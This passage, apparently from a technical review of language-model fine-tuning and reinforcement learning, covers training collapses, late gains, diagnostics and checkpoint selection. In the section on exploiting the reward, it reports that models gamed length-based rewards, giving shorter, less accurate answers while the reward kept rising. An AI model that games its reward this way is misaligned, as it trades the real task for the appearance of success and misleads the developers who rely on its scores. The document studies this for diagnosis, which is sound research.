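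The evaluation loss barely reflected how severe these changes were. After three updates at $10^{-4}$, Qwen3-ASR transcribed unrelated sentences as strings of repeated words meaning "today" and "only". Two of the paper's three examples have an error rate of 200%, the highest possible under the length limit, which means no character was correct. The same run later recovered and trained successfully.

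Wang and colleagues looked for the layers that caused the collapse by building hybrid models, with some layers from the original model and the rest from an early checkpoint. Many hybrids performed badly, and the layers responsible differed between models and from one update to the next. By the tenth update, the old and new layers worked together better. The collapse may therefore have happened because parts of the network changed at different speeds and temporarily stopped working well together.

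Warm-up helped in some cases. When the learning rate rose gradually over the first 2% of training, about eight updates, FireRed-LLM largely avoided the early jump in errors. Qwen3-ASR had a smaller and later jump at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but at $10^{-5}$ its early loss of accuracy on standard Mandarin got worse. The final error rates were similar with and without warm-up.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues prevented the jump in errors by changing the early updates, but the models' Mandarin recognition still deteriorated later in training. A sudden drop and a gradual loss of older abilities can thus occur in the same run for different reasons.

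These collapses came at the start of training, so they don't explain a drop after dozens of epochs. The closest late example in a language model is Ren and colleagues' most aggressive run, which scored almost 15 points lower on GPQA-Diamond after twelve epochs than after fourteen. Even an unpaired comparison on 198 questions has a standard error of only about 5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

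### Finding the cause

When a score drops suddenly, the developer should first test both checkpoints again, with several seeds and on more tasks. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{8d}{\Delta^2}$$

If the checkpoints disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 160 tasks. Scoring the same weights twice also tests the evaluation. *Linger and Lose* (2026), a study of language models with low-precision weights, reports scores of 0.217 and 0.225 from two evaluations of the same checkpoint. The scores should have matched, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

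If the drop remains, the developer can test the neighbouring checkpoints on the same enlarged set. A low score at one checkpoint with good scores on either side suggests a temporary disturbance, while a lasting fall suggests that the model has lost something the task requires. If the checkpoints are far apart, the developer can resume training from the last good one and save more often. This works best if that checkpoint includes Adam's running averages as well as the weights, because without them the new run may not follow the same path.

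The developer can then read the outputs to separate unusable answers from wrong decisions. The most informative outputs come from tasks that the earlier checkpoint completed and the later one failed. The developer can count how many of these failures hit the length limit, repeat the same text or contain an invalid action. If most do, a stricter output format or a different rule for when to stop generating may restore much of the score without further training. If the outputs look normal but contain a wrong choice, the first step where the two checkpoints differ shows what has changed.

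Finally, the developer should check the training loss, the validation loss and the size of the gradients around the time of the drop. A spike in all three would suggest a problem with the optimiser, and the developer could try a lower learning rate, a decaying schedule or a lower $\beta_2$. Smooth curves don't rule out a problem, as the Flan-T5 and speech models show. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, also argue that no single signal, including gradient size, reliably reveals developing instability, though much of their evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

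Nobody has established the cause of the ALFWorld drops. Ferraz and colleagues mention them only briefly, without proposing an explanation. Some of the drops could be chance, because there are so few test tasks. Small errors that build up over many steps, or a brief optimiser disturbance, could also explain them.

A larger test would be a good start, and it could draw on 1,805 hard tasks in the ALFWorld training set that Ferraz and colleagues did not use to fine-tune the agents. Testing the version without retrieval on 600 of them would reduce the standard error of a single score from 6.4 points to about 2. Testing the version with retrieval would need more care, because its prompts could include recordings of the test tasks.

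## What happens in long reinforcement learning runs?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to the training problems, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data therefore change as the model changes, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers. Because the problems come without reference texts to imitate, developers have no fixed validation loss to watch. They instead track the reward on the training problems, the score on held-out problems, and properties of the answers such as their length. Late gains occur in these runs too, but a model can also collapse, going from solving most test problems to solving almost none. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

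### Learning from a group of answers

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. At each step, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. Each answer earns a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The direction and strength of the update then depend on the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

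Here $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This explains why some runs stay flat for so long and why some never recover from a collapse.

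### Late gains from a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem, copied 128 times to fill a batch. The model wrote eight answers per copy, or 1,024 at every step. One of the problems they tried asks how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail, and the model already solved most of it before this training.

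Accuracy on the sail problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on a geometry problem instead raised the average by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training on 1,209 problems raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the best result from training on a single problem was about as good. With the 1,209 problems, test scores stopped improving after about step 1,000, although training accuracy had still not levelled off at step 2,000.

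The model overfitted late in the run. At step 1,860, its reasoning about the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500. A developer who read only the training outputs might have discarded a good checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues also changed parts of the training objective to see which ones mattered. The entropy bonus in the table rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, and the KL penalty penalises it for moving away from the original model. Each score is the highest percentage from any checkpoint, which slightly overstates the performance of all the trained models.

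| Training objective | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| Reward | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Entropy bonus alone | 63.4 | 8.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the late improvement is not grokking because weight decay made little difference. Some networks grok without weight decay, so that argument is weak. The late improvement on the sail problem was small compared with the earlier improvement, which is better evidence against grokking.

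The last row shows a surprising result: the entropy bonus alone raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points, without any reward for correct answers. Some of this gain came from format, since the untrained model sometimes never stated a final answer. The reward mattered much more on the harder AIME problems, where the bonus alone added only about 2 points. The late gain also depended on variety in the model's outputs, since the average score improved little after step 150 without the entropy bonus.

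The effect also varies between models. Training on the sail problem raised the average score on six tests from 22.4% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 17.5% to 19.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### Do thousands of steps help?

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found that formatting improves first and reasoning later. About 86% of the total change in the model's internal features came within the first 50 steps, and most of the early improvement was in formatting. After an apparent plateau, 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting is unlikely to explain this later gain, because the scorer was lenient.

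NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much larger effort, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The final model outperformed the original by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. However, the researchers split the training into successive runs, and between runs they added data, changed the reward and varied the number of answers per problem. The result shows that a long programme of training can keep improving a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps.

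Training for longer can improve a model very little. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), researchers trained a model to propose concepts that guide another model's answers. They normally stopped at 200 steps, but extended two runs to 750 and 900. Performance levelled off after the first few hundred steps, and one of the two runs later collapsed.

### Zero reward, then a rapid rise

Some late gains are far more abrupt. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a syntax for programming puzzles about a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the target puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The model did not improve when training rewarded only programs that passed every test case, because every program scored zero.

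Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for the share of test cases passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when still almost no program passed all the cases. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

Compounding could explain much of this pattern, because each success makes later ones more likely. The model wrote 768 programs per step. At a success rate of 0.01%, it gets a success to learn from about once every 13 steps. At 1%, it gets about eight per step. If the rate doubled every 50 steps, for example, it would take about 330 steps to climb from 0.01% to 1%, and it would look flat throughout on a graph with a linear scale.

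*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) adds a theoretical explanation for long plateaus. While the reward on hard problems is near zero, training on easier problems can keep improving the internal features needed to solve the hard ones. When the gap in difficulty is large, the theory predicts a long plateau followed by a rapid rise.

Sun and colleagues call the rise grokking, but the model had not fitted its training problems beforehand, since even the training reward was near zero during the plateau.

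Training for longer doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial score rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several methods on a graph-search task, including rewards for partial progress and for varied answers. None worked when the original model never produced a correct answer, but adding easier problems to the training set worked. The easier problems may need to resemble the hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that training on one kind of intermediate puzzle prepared the model for the target puzzles, but another kind of similar difficulty did not.

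A developer with a flat run should therefore check whether any answers succeed and whether partial scores are still rising. If neither is true, training on easier problems is more likely to help than training for more steps.

### What counts as a collapse?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, define a run as collapsed when accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps and the model's reasoning has shortened to an average of under 500 tokens on MATH-500. The time requirement helps to exclude a single unlucky test, but they tested only every 200 steps, so two low scores in a row could meet it.

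They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with rewards intended to shorten its reasoning. All the runs below gave a bonus for short correct answers, and three also applied a length-based penalty to wrong answers, with weight $\beta$. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, with average tokens per answer in brackets. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

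| Step | No penalty, run A | No penalty, run B | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2 (5,142) | 87.8 (4,753) | 89.2 (4,666) | 88.0 (4,793) | 88.2 (5,111) |
| 400 | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.8 (2,778) | 87.8 (2,879) | 88.0 (3,366) | 86.8 (3,874) |
| 600 | 88.0 (3,937) | 80.6 (1,634) | 76.0 (1,598) | 83.8 (1,823) | 87.6 (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0 (2,977) | 67.8 (970) | 65.4 (1,005) | 62.8 (832) | 82.8 (1,812) |
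| 1,000 | 87.8 (2,571) | 55.8 (984) | 62.4 (881) | 56.0 (594) | 67.8 (1,392) |
| 1,200 | 84.4 (2,255) | 59.6 (591) | 65.8 (901) | 61.8 (991) | 66.2 (1,453) |

Runs A and B had the same settings but different random seeds, and only B collapsed. The timing of collapses also varied, and the run with the smallest penalty collapsed before the one with the largest. A developer therefore can't assume that a step count that was safe in one run will be safe in the next.

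Length gave an earlier warning than accuracy. At step 400, all five runs scored within two points of each other. The two with the shortest answers were the first to fall, and the one with the longest answers was the only one that held up. The speed of the change probably matters more than the length itself, since run A later reached similar lengths with little loss of accuracy. (The lengths in the table include the final response, so they can't confirm the 500-token condition, which applies to the reasoning alone.)

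### Exploiting the reward

A model can raise its reward in ways the developer didn't intend, such as by writing shorter but less accurate answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, all eight methods that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that rewarded brevity only in correct answers or used a simple length threshold.

Lee and colleagues' explanation starts from groups in which every answer is wrong. The rewards then differ only because of the length penalty, and dividing by their standard deviation removes the penalty's scale, so a penalty of 0.01 has as much effect as one of 0.10. The division also limits the advantage to about 3.9 in a group of 16 answers, so they are wrong to claim that it can grow without limit.

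A more serious problem is that their formula for the $\beta$ runs, as printed, deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, while their explanation assumes the opposite. Unless the formula contains an error, the mechanism behind the collapses is unsettled, though their pattern is clear.

Their remedy gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers, adjusts it to the recent average length, and weakens it whenever accuracy falls by 2 points or more. At step 1,200, the model scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens per answer. Since runs A and B diverged so much, the method needs testing with more seeds.

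The general warning sign is a reward that rises while the held-out score falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy for rewards with several parts, similar to that of Lee and colleagues, is to make the additional rewards depend on a correct answer.

### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers more alike. As the model's entropy falls, the answers in a group more often earn the same reward, and GRPO can learn only from differences in reward within a group. The NVIDIA researchers found that sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the fall in entropy.

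They had more success with a small KL penalty and a looser limit on probability increases, which let each update raise a token's probability by up to 40% but lower it by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.014 in one step instead of 0.012, so rare alternatives could gain probability faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that adjusting these limits could prevent the loss of variety.

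When coding scores fell sharply midway through NVIDIA's training, the researchers recovered them with a reset. They replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model in training and cleared the optimiser's running averages. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear which helped.

Low entropy is an ambiguous warning, however. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods. One of them drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its final models still scored 61% and 71% on MATH-500. Another method, Clip-Cov, is designed to preserve variety by blocking the updates that reduce it most. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still scored 60.8% at step 3,600, but by step 4,000 its score had fallen to 0.2%, and it never recovered. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer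 in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer fails, the advantages vanish, so training on the reward can't restore the model's performance.

Entropy can also rise during a collapse, as it did in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, where about 60% of outputs hit the length limit near step 720. A sharp change in entropy in either direction is therefore a reason to check the share of answers that finish properly.

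### Two programs that disagree

Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the weight updates with another. The two use the same weights but round intermediate results differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the generating program did, it would give a 3,000-token answer about 20 times the probability. Real differences partly cancel out, but the updates are still computed from answers generated by what is in effect a slightly different model.

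In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch between training and inference to BF16, the usual number format. BF16 is less precise than FP16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a smaller range. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16. Switching to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and model families.

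Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that FP16 did not prevent collapse in their runs. With a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the validation accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch between the two programs jumped. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch but slowed learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large updates move the model into regions where small rounding errors have bigger effects. They also tried correcting each update by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. Most versions of this correction only delayed the collapse, but one prevented it.

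By around step 100, long before the collapse, the average answer had grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues multiply the step at which this surge occurs by about 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. On the 4-billion-parameter model, halving every 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving every 250 only delayed it. They chose the factor of 1.8 using only two models.

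Longer answers can also be a sign of progress. In some of NVIDIA's runs, validation scores improved while answers got longer. A surge in length is therefore a good reason to test more often, but not to end the run.

### A learning rate held at its peak

The runs by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learning rate and the numerical mismatch can act together. Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that, with batches of 64, a constant learning rate could cause collapse with every fine-tuning method they tried. A short warm-up followed by a cosine decay to 15% of the peak prevented it. They note that other researchers found constant rates stable with large batches, which average out more of the noise in each update.

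A growing gradient is one warning sign. Gradients should shrink as a model fits its training problems, but they grew in Zhang and colleagues' run, which suggests that noise had come to dominate the updates.

A decaying learning rate doesn't prevent every collapse. Kazakov and Javat used the decaying schedule to train Qwen3-8B with LoRA on difficult mathematics. The model scored 73.1% at rank 64 but only 4.7% at rank 128, and larger batches did not fix the high-rank runs.

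### A practitioner's checklist

Verma's book lists failures from one author's project, which ran on one or a few GPUs. It can't show how common each failure is, but it pairs symptoms with the first things to check.

| Symptom | First checks |
|---|---|
| The reward stays at zero | Differences in reward within a group, the code that extracts answers, the reward for format |
| The reward rises while the test score falls | Each part of the reward, the model's behaviour |
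| Entropy collapses, then explodes | Entropy, the spread of rewards, answer length |
| A test result doesn't reproduce | Sample size, decoding settings, the code that extracts answers |

Some of these problems can occur without a long run. The entropy of Verma's search agent collapsed at step 30. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test examples changed when Verma used 500.

Software faults can look similar. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, list errors from large runs on Huawei hardware, such as a failure to copy updated weights correctly between programs. They warn that these faults may appear only after prolonged training.

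### What carries over to supervised fine-tuning?

Some warning signs, such as unfinished answers and sudden changes in length, apply to both kinds of training. A decaying learning rate reduces some of the risk in both.

The late gains that appear after training accuracy levels off are harder to transfer to supervised fine-tuning. A supervised model sees the same text each time it returns to an example, whereas a model in reinforcement learning can produce more than a million different answers to a single problem, so it may still have something to learn after it solves the problem reliably. A supervised model also gets a training signal from every reference token from the start, so the jumps from zero reward in reinforcement learning are no reason to keep training a supervised model through a long flat score.

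Supervised training has no reward to exploit and doesn't depend on differences within a group of answers. It also avoids the mismatch between programs, because the model doesn't generate its own training text. Most importantly, a damaged supervised model keeps training on good answers, which may be why the Flan-T5 model and some of the speech models recovered. A model that collapses during reinforcement learning trains on its own bad answers, so unless some of them still succeed, continuing the run is unlikely to help and the developer will need a checkpoint from before the collapse.

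## Which checkpoint should be kept?

If the learning rate decayed and the run ended normally, other checkpoints are rarely much better than the final one. In the largest direct comparison, searching for a better checkpoint gained almost nothing on average, and choosing the one with the lowest validation loss gave a slightly worse model than keeping the last. But those runs lasted only a few epochs, and a search can still find a better checkpoint when a run ends badly.

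### Lowest validation loss

Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss requires only reference answers and a quick calculation, and common training software can do it automatically. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026), for example, fine-tuned three models on Nepali written in the Latin alphabet. Each run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 updates, and the software then reloaded the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that checkpoint came at update 2,200, near the end of the second epoch, so the rule discarded all the training from the third.

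The lowest-loss rule works best for comparing one-epoch runs of the same model on the same data, where a lower loss usually went with better answers. It fails when there is a late gain. On HotpotQA, it would typically have chosen the checkpoint from the first epoch and lost about 4 points.

O'Neill and colleagues tested on their business tasks whether also measuring flatness would improve the rule. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Among runs with the same loss, it did not reliably identify the models with better answers. In their runs of one to eight epochs, flatter models tended to follow general instructions slightly better but score lower on the task itself, so measuring flatness can't replace testing either ability.

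### Memorisation of the training set

A developer can also watch how much of the training data the model has memorised. Kopiczko and colleagues measured this on a fixed sample of 200 training examples, which requires no held-out data or generated text. The check suits long reasoning data, where their models stopped improving at about the point when they had fully memorised the training data.

The share of training tokens a model has memorised is an imprecise guide to which checkpoint to keep. Qwen3-4B scored best when it had memorised about 96% of them, so a developer who waited for 100% would have trained it for too long. The measure also stops changing once it reaches 100%, so it can't distinguish between later checkpoints or reveal a sudden drop in score.

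Those results come from separate runs, so memorisation is better evidence about how many epochs to plan than about which checkpoint to keep from a single run. There is little evidence that it is a useful signal for short answers.

### Four rules on the same runs

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared several rules for choosing a checkpoint on the same 75 completed runs. The runs had 1,038 checkpoints in total and covered 24 combinations of model, task and training method. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the runs trained on mathematics with LoRA. The median difference in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, so the choice could matter.

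They compared four rules:

- Keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
- Keep the one that answers the most validation questions correctly when it generates its own answers.
- Keep the one that agrees most often with the other checkpoints.
- Keep the final checkpoint.

The agreement rule needs questions but no reference answers. For each question, the developer finds the most common answer among all the checkpoints, then counts how often each checkpoint gives that answer.

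Across the 75 runs, checkpoints chosen by loss were 0.76 points less accurate than the final checkpoints (95% interval: 0.22 to 1.32). For the other rules, the most detailed analysis covers 60 mathematics runs in 19 configurations. Chang and colleagues used about 300 validation examples to choose checkpoints and scored them on separate test questions.

They then repeated the comparison on commonsense questions, with 12 new runs in four configurations. They fixed the method before training and chose the checkpoints before looking at any test results, which left little room for favourable choices. This time they used 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. The table shows how each rule compared with keeping the final checkpoint, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

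| Rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct generated answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Choosing a checkpoint by its generated answers clearly beat choosing by loss, by 0.71 points in mathematics and 1.05 on the commonsense questions. But keeping the final checkpoint, without using the validation set, worked about as well as choosing by generated answers, so a comparison with loss alone overstates how useful the rule is.

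The average of 0.01 points combines gains and losses. Choosing a checkpoint by its generated answers worked better than keeping the final one in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and worse in the other 10. Chang and colleagues treat the comparison as unresolved, because an interval that includes zero does not prove that the two rules are equally good. In these settings, though, an average gain of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

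Choosing a checkpoint with a small validation set can give a worse model than keeping the final one. When the choice was based on generated answers to only 32 commonsense questions, the chosen model was about 0.8 points less accurate than the final checkpoint. In mathematics, the corresponding loss was 0.3 points. With so few answers, noise sometimes led to the choice of a weaker checkpoint.

In mathematics, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 improved the loss rule's choice of checkpoint by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.32 when the choice was based on generated answers. A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the loss, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss still isn't the one with the best answers, so the loss rule's problem there was evidently not noise.

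The agreement rule did at least as well as scoring against reference answers, so it is useful when reference answers are expensive. It probably works because wrong answers vary more than right ones, so the most common answer is usually right. However, it needs short answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. For example, two agents can clean the same plate with different sequences of actions, which would count as disagreement if the rule required exact matches.

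The rule could also penalise a late gain. Suppose a run has 11 checkpoints, and on some question the first seven give the same wrong answer while the last four give the right one. The rule counts this question in favour of the first seven. In a long run where the model keeps improving, the best checkpoints may be those that disagree with the majority.

### What about longer runs?

The runs in this comparison lasted between 249 and 756 updates. With about 2,700 training examples in batches of 32, that is roughly three to nine epochs if each model trained on a single GPU. The learning rate also decayed, so the weights changed less and less towards the end. This helps to explain why the final checkpoint did so well.

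*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also trained its search agents with a decaying learning rate, with a similar result. After seven epochs, the final checkpoint was within a point of the best one on all four datasets.

In the 50-epoch runs by Ferraz and colleagues, which used a constant learning rate, the late gains favour keeping the final checkpoint over one chosen by loss. But if one of the sharp drops had come at the end, always keeping the final checkpoint would have meant keeping a bad one without any warning. The more gradual decline in Ren and colleagues' most aggressive run would also have gone undetected under this rule.

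An average over mostly healthy runs hides how useful testing is when a run ends in a sudden drop. Suppose one run in 50 ends with a 20-point drop, and the developer avoids it by testing checkpoints. Testing saves 20 points in that run but only 0.4 points per run on average, which would be hard to detect in an experiment with 60 runs.

Large drops are also much easier to detect than small improvements. If two checkpoints get different results on 30% of tasks, the difference between their scores on a 300-task test has a standard error of about 3 points. That is small enough to detect a 20-point drop but not a 1-point improvement. It therefore makes sense to keep the final checkpoint unless an earlier one is clearly better.

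Keeping the final checkpoint, the default, works best when the learning rate decays during training. O'Neill and colleagues compared decaying and constant rates in one-epoch LoRA runs at their recommended learning rate, and the decaying rate gave a lower validation loss in all six comparisons. Keeping the final checkpoint is also the simplest rule for a short run. *Parametric Skills* (2026), for example, trained LoRA agents on ALFWorld for one epoch and tested only the final weights.

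### Why the best score is too high

The highest of several noisy scores overstates how good that checkpoint is, because a checkpoint is more likely to come first if chance raised its score on the test tasks.

Suppose a run has 11 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50%, and each is scored on 61 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 6.4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be on average 1.59 standard errors, or about 10 points, too high. The developer will typically see a "best" checkpoint at around 60%, even though all 11 are equally good.

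In practice all the checkpoints face the same tasks, which reduces the exaggeration. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score and doesn't affect which checkpoint comes out on top. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints matters. If any two checkpoints disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, the expected excess for the best of 11 equally good checkpoints is approximately

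$$1.59 \times \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

With 61 tasks and 10% disagreement, this comes to 4.5 points instead of 10.

Chang and colleagues measured the exaggeration directly. For each of their 75 runs, they split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half. The formula gives an excess of about 1.4 points for 660 questions and 10% disagreement, which is close to what they found, although their runs had different numbers of questions and checkpoints.

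A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its test score and then reports that same score will usually overstate the checkpoint's performance. The checkpoint may still be good. Testing it on new tasks removes the bias, as long as the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

### How many tasks are enough?

The table assumes that any two checkpoints disagree on 10% of tasks. The last column gives the real difference that a test has about an 80% chance of detecting.

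| Tasks | Standard error of the difference | Excess for the best of 11 equal checkpoints | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 250 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 4,000 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

With 1,000 tasks, a developer can identify a checkpoint that is 3 points worse than its neighbour but will often miss a difference of 1 point. On the full test sets in Chang and colleagues' 75 runs, the best checkpoint scored 0.97 points higher than the final one on average, and part of that gap was luck. Reliably detecting the rest would take many thousands of tasks.

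Checkpoints that are far apart in a run usually give different results on more tasks, so comparing them requires a larger test. The developer can count these differences in a small pilot and adjust the number of tasks accordingly. Saving fewer checkpoints also helps a little. With five equally good candidates instead of 11, the expected excess falls by about a quarter.

### Combining several checkpoints

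A developer can also combine neighbouring checkpoints instead of choosing between them. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested this on seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores rose over the long term but fluctuated between checkpoints on eight of nine kinds of task. Answers to the same question often switched between right and wrong, even late in training, and larger models were not consistently steadier.

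Nishida and colleagues combined 2 to 20 neighbouring checkpoints in two ways. Weight averaging takes the mean of each weight across the checkpoints to produce a single model. Majority voting runs every checkpoint on each question and keeps the most common answer. Both methods made scores steadier and often slightly higher. In one setting, averaging raised the largest model's overall score from 0.477 to 0.483 and reduced its standard deviation across late checkpoints from 0.006 to 0.004.

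Their explanation for the steadier scores is that neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. Over such short distances, the score $L$ changes almost in a straight line as the weights change, so for $n$ checkpoints with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$,

$$L\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\right) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta_i)$$

If the score changes roughly linearly with the weights, a model made by averaging several checkpoints should score about as well as those checkpoints do on average. That average varies less from one window of checkpoints to the next than a single checkpoint's score does. The linear approximation predicts only a steadier score, so the small improvements must come from something it leaves out.

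Averaging a collapsed checkpoint with good ones may spoil the result. If three checkpoints score 75% and a fourth scores 35%, their mean score is 65%. The mean may not predict the averaged model's score at all, because a collapsed checkpoint can behave very differently from its neighbours. A developer should test each checkpoint before averaging and leave out any that have clearly failed.

Nishida and colleagues apply the same argument to voting, but a majority vote can be more accurate than the average checkpoint. If three checkpoints each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. Checkpoints from the same run share many mistakes, so the real gain will be smaller. Voting also works only with short answers, and a vote among 20 checkpoints takes 20 times as much computation per question as a single checkpoint or an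 averaged model.

These experiments concern pretraining, so they don't show that averaging helps in fine-tuning. Averaging acts much like a decaying learning rate, so it probably helps more after a run with a constant rate, like the 50-epoch agent runs. With LoRA, the developer should average the products of the small matrices, because averaging the matrices separately gives a different result.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

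Reinforcement learning produces a score for every training answer anyway, so a developer can try to choose a checkpoint from the training records alone. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose to judge each checkpoint by the hardest problems that the model has recently tried:

1. Take all the training problems from the last 100 steps before the checkpoint.
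2. Rank them by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its own answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few per cent, and average their rewards.

The method keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that most checkpoints can solve the easy problems, so the hard ones distinguish better between them. The method requires no extra generation and no validation set.

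Nguyen and colleagues tested their selection method with three models of up to about 1 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems. They trained for 1,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100, and compared five selection rules on four benchmarks. Their method came first or tied for first in 20 of 36 comparisons, while keeping the final checkpoint did so in 7.

The advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. The method beat the final checkpoint by an average of 1.5 points on MATH-500, 2.8 points on problems from the AMC 2023 competition, and only 0.2 points on the other two benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues used MATH-500 scores to decide what percentage of problems to keep, so the measured gain on that benchmark is probably too high. The AMC set has only 50 problems, so each problem is worth 2 points.

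The choice of checkpoint can rest on very few problems. For the weakest model, it was based on 3% of the problems in a 100-step window, or 24 of 800. A 10-step window worked almost as well, but 3% of that is only two or three problems. Each checkpoint is also evaluated on different training problems, so an easier batch can make one look better.

A window of 100 steps could also hide a sudden collapse. If the model fails only in the last five steps before a checkpoint, most of the rewards in the window still come from before it failed. The method can shortlist checkpoints in reinforcement learning with little extra computation, but the developer still needs to test the chosen one. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't record rewards, so the method doesn't apply there.

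### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model with 8 billion parameters to turn plain-English questions into database queries. A program can run each query and check whether it returns the right rows. The company has 4,000 training examples with short answers and 2,000 test questions, which it splits at random into a choosing set and a confirmation set of 1,000 each. The numbers below are invented.

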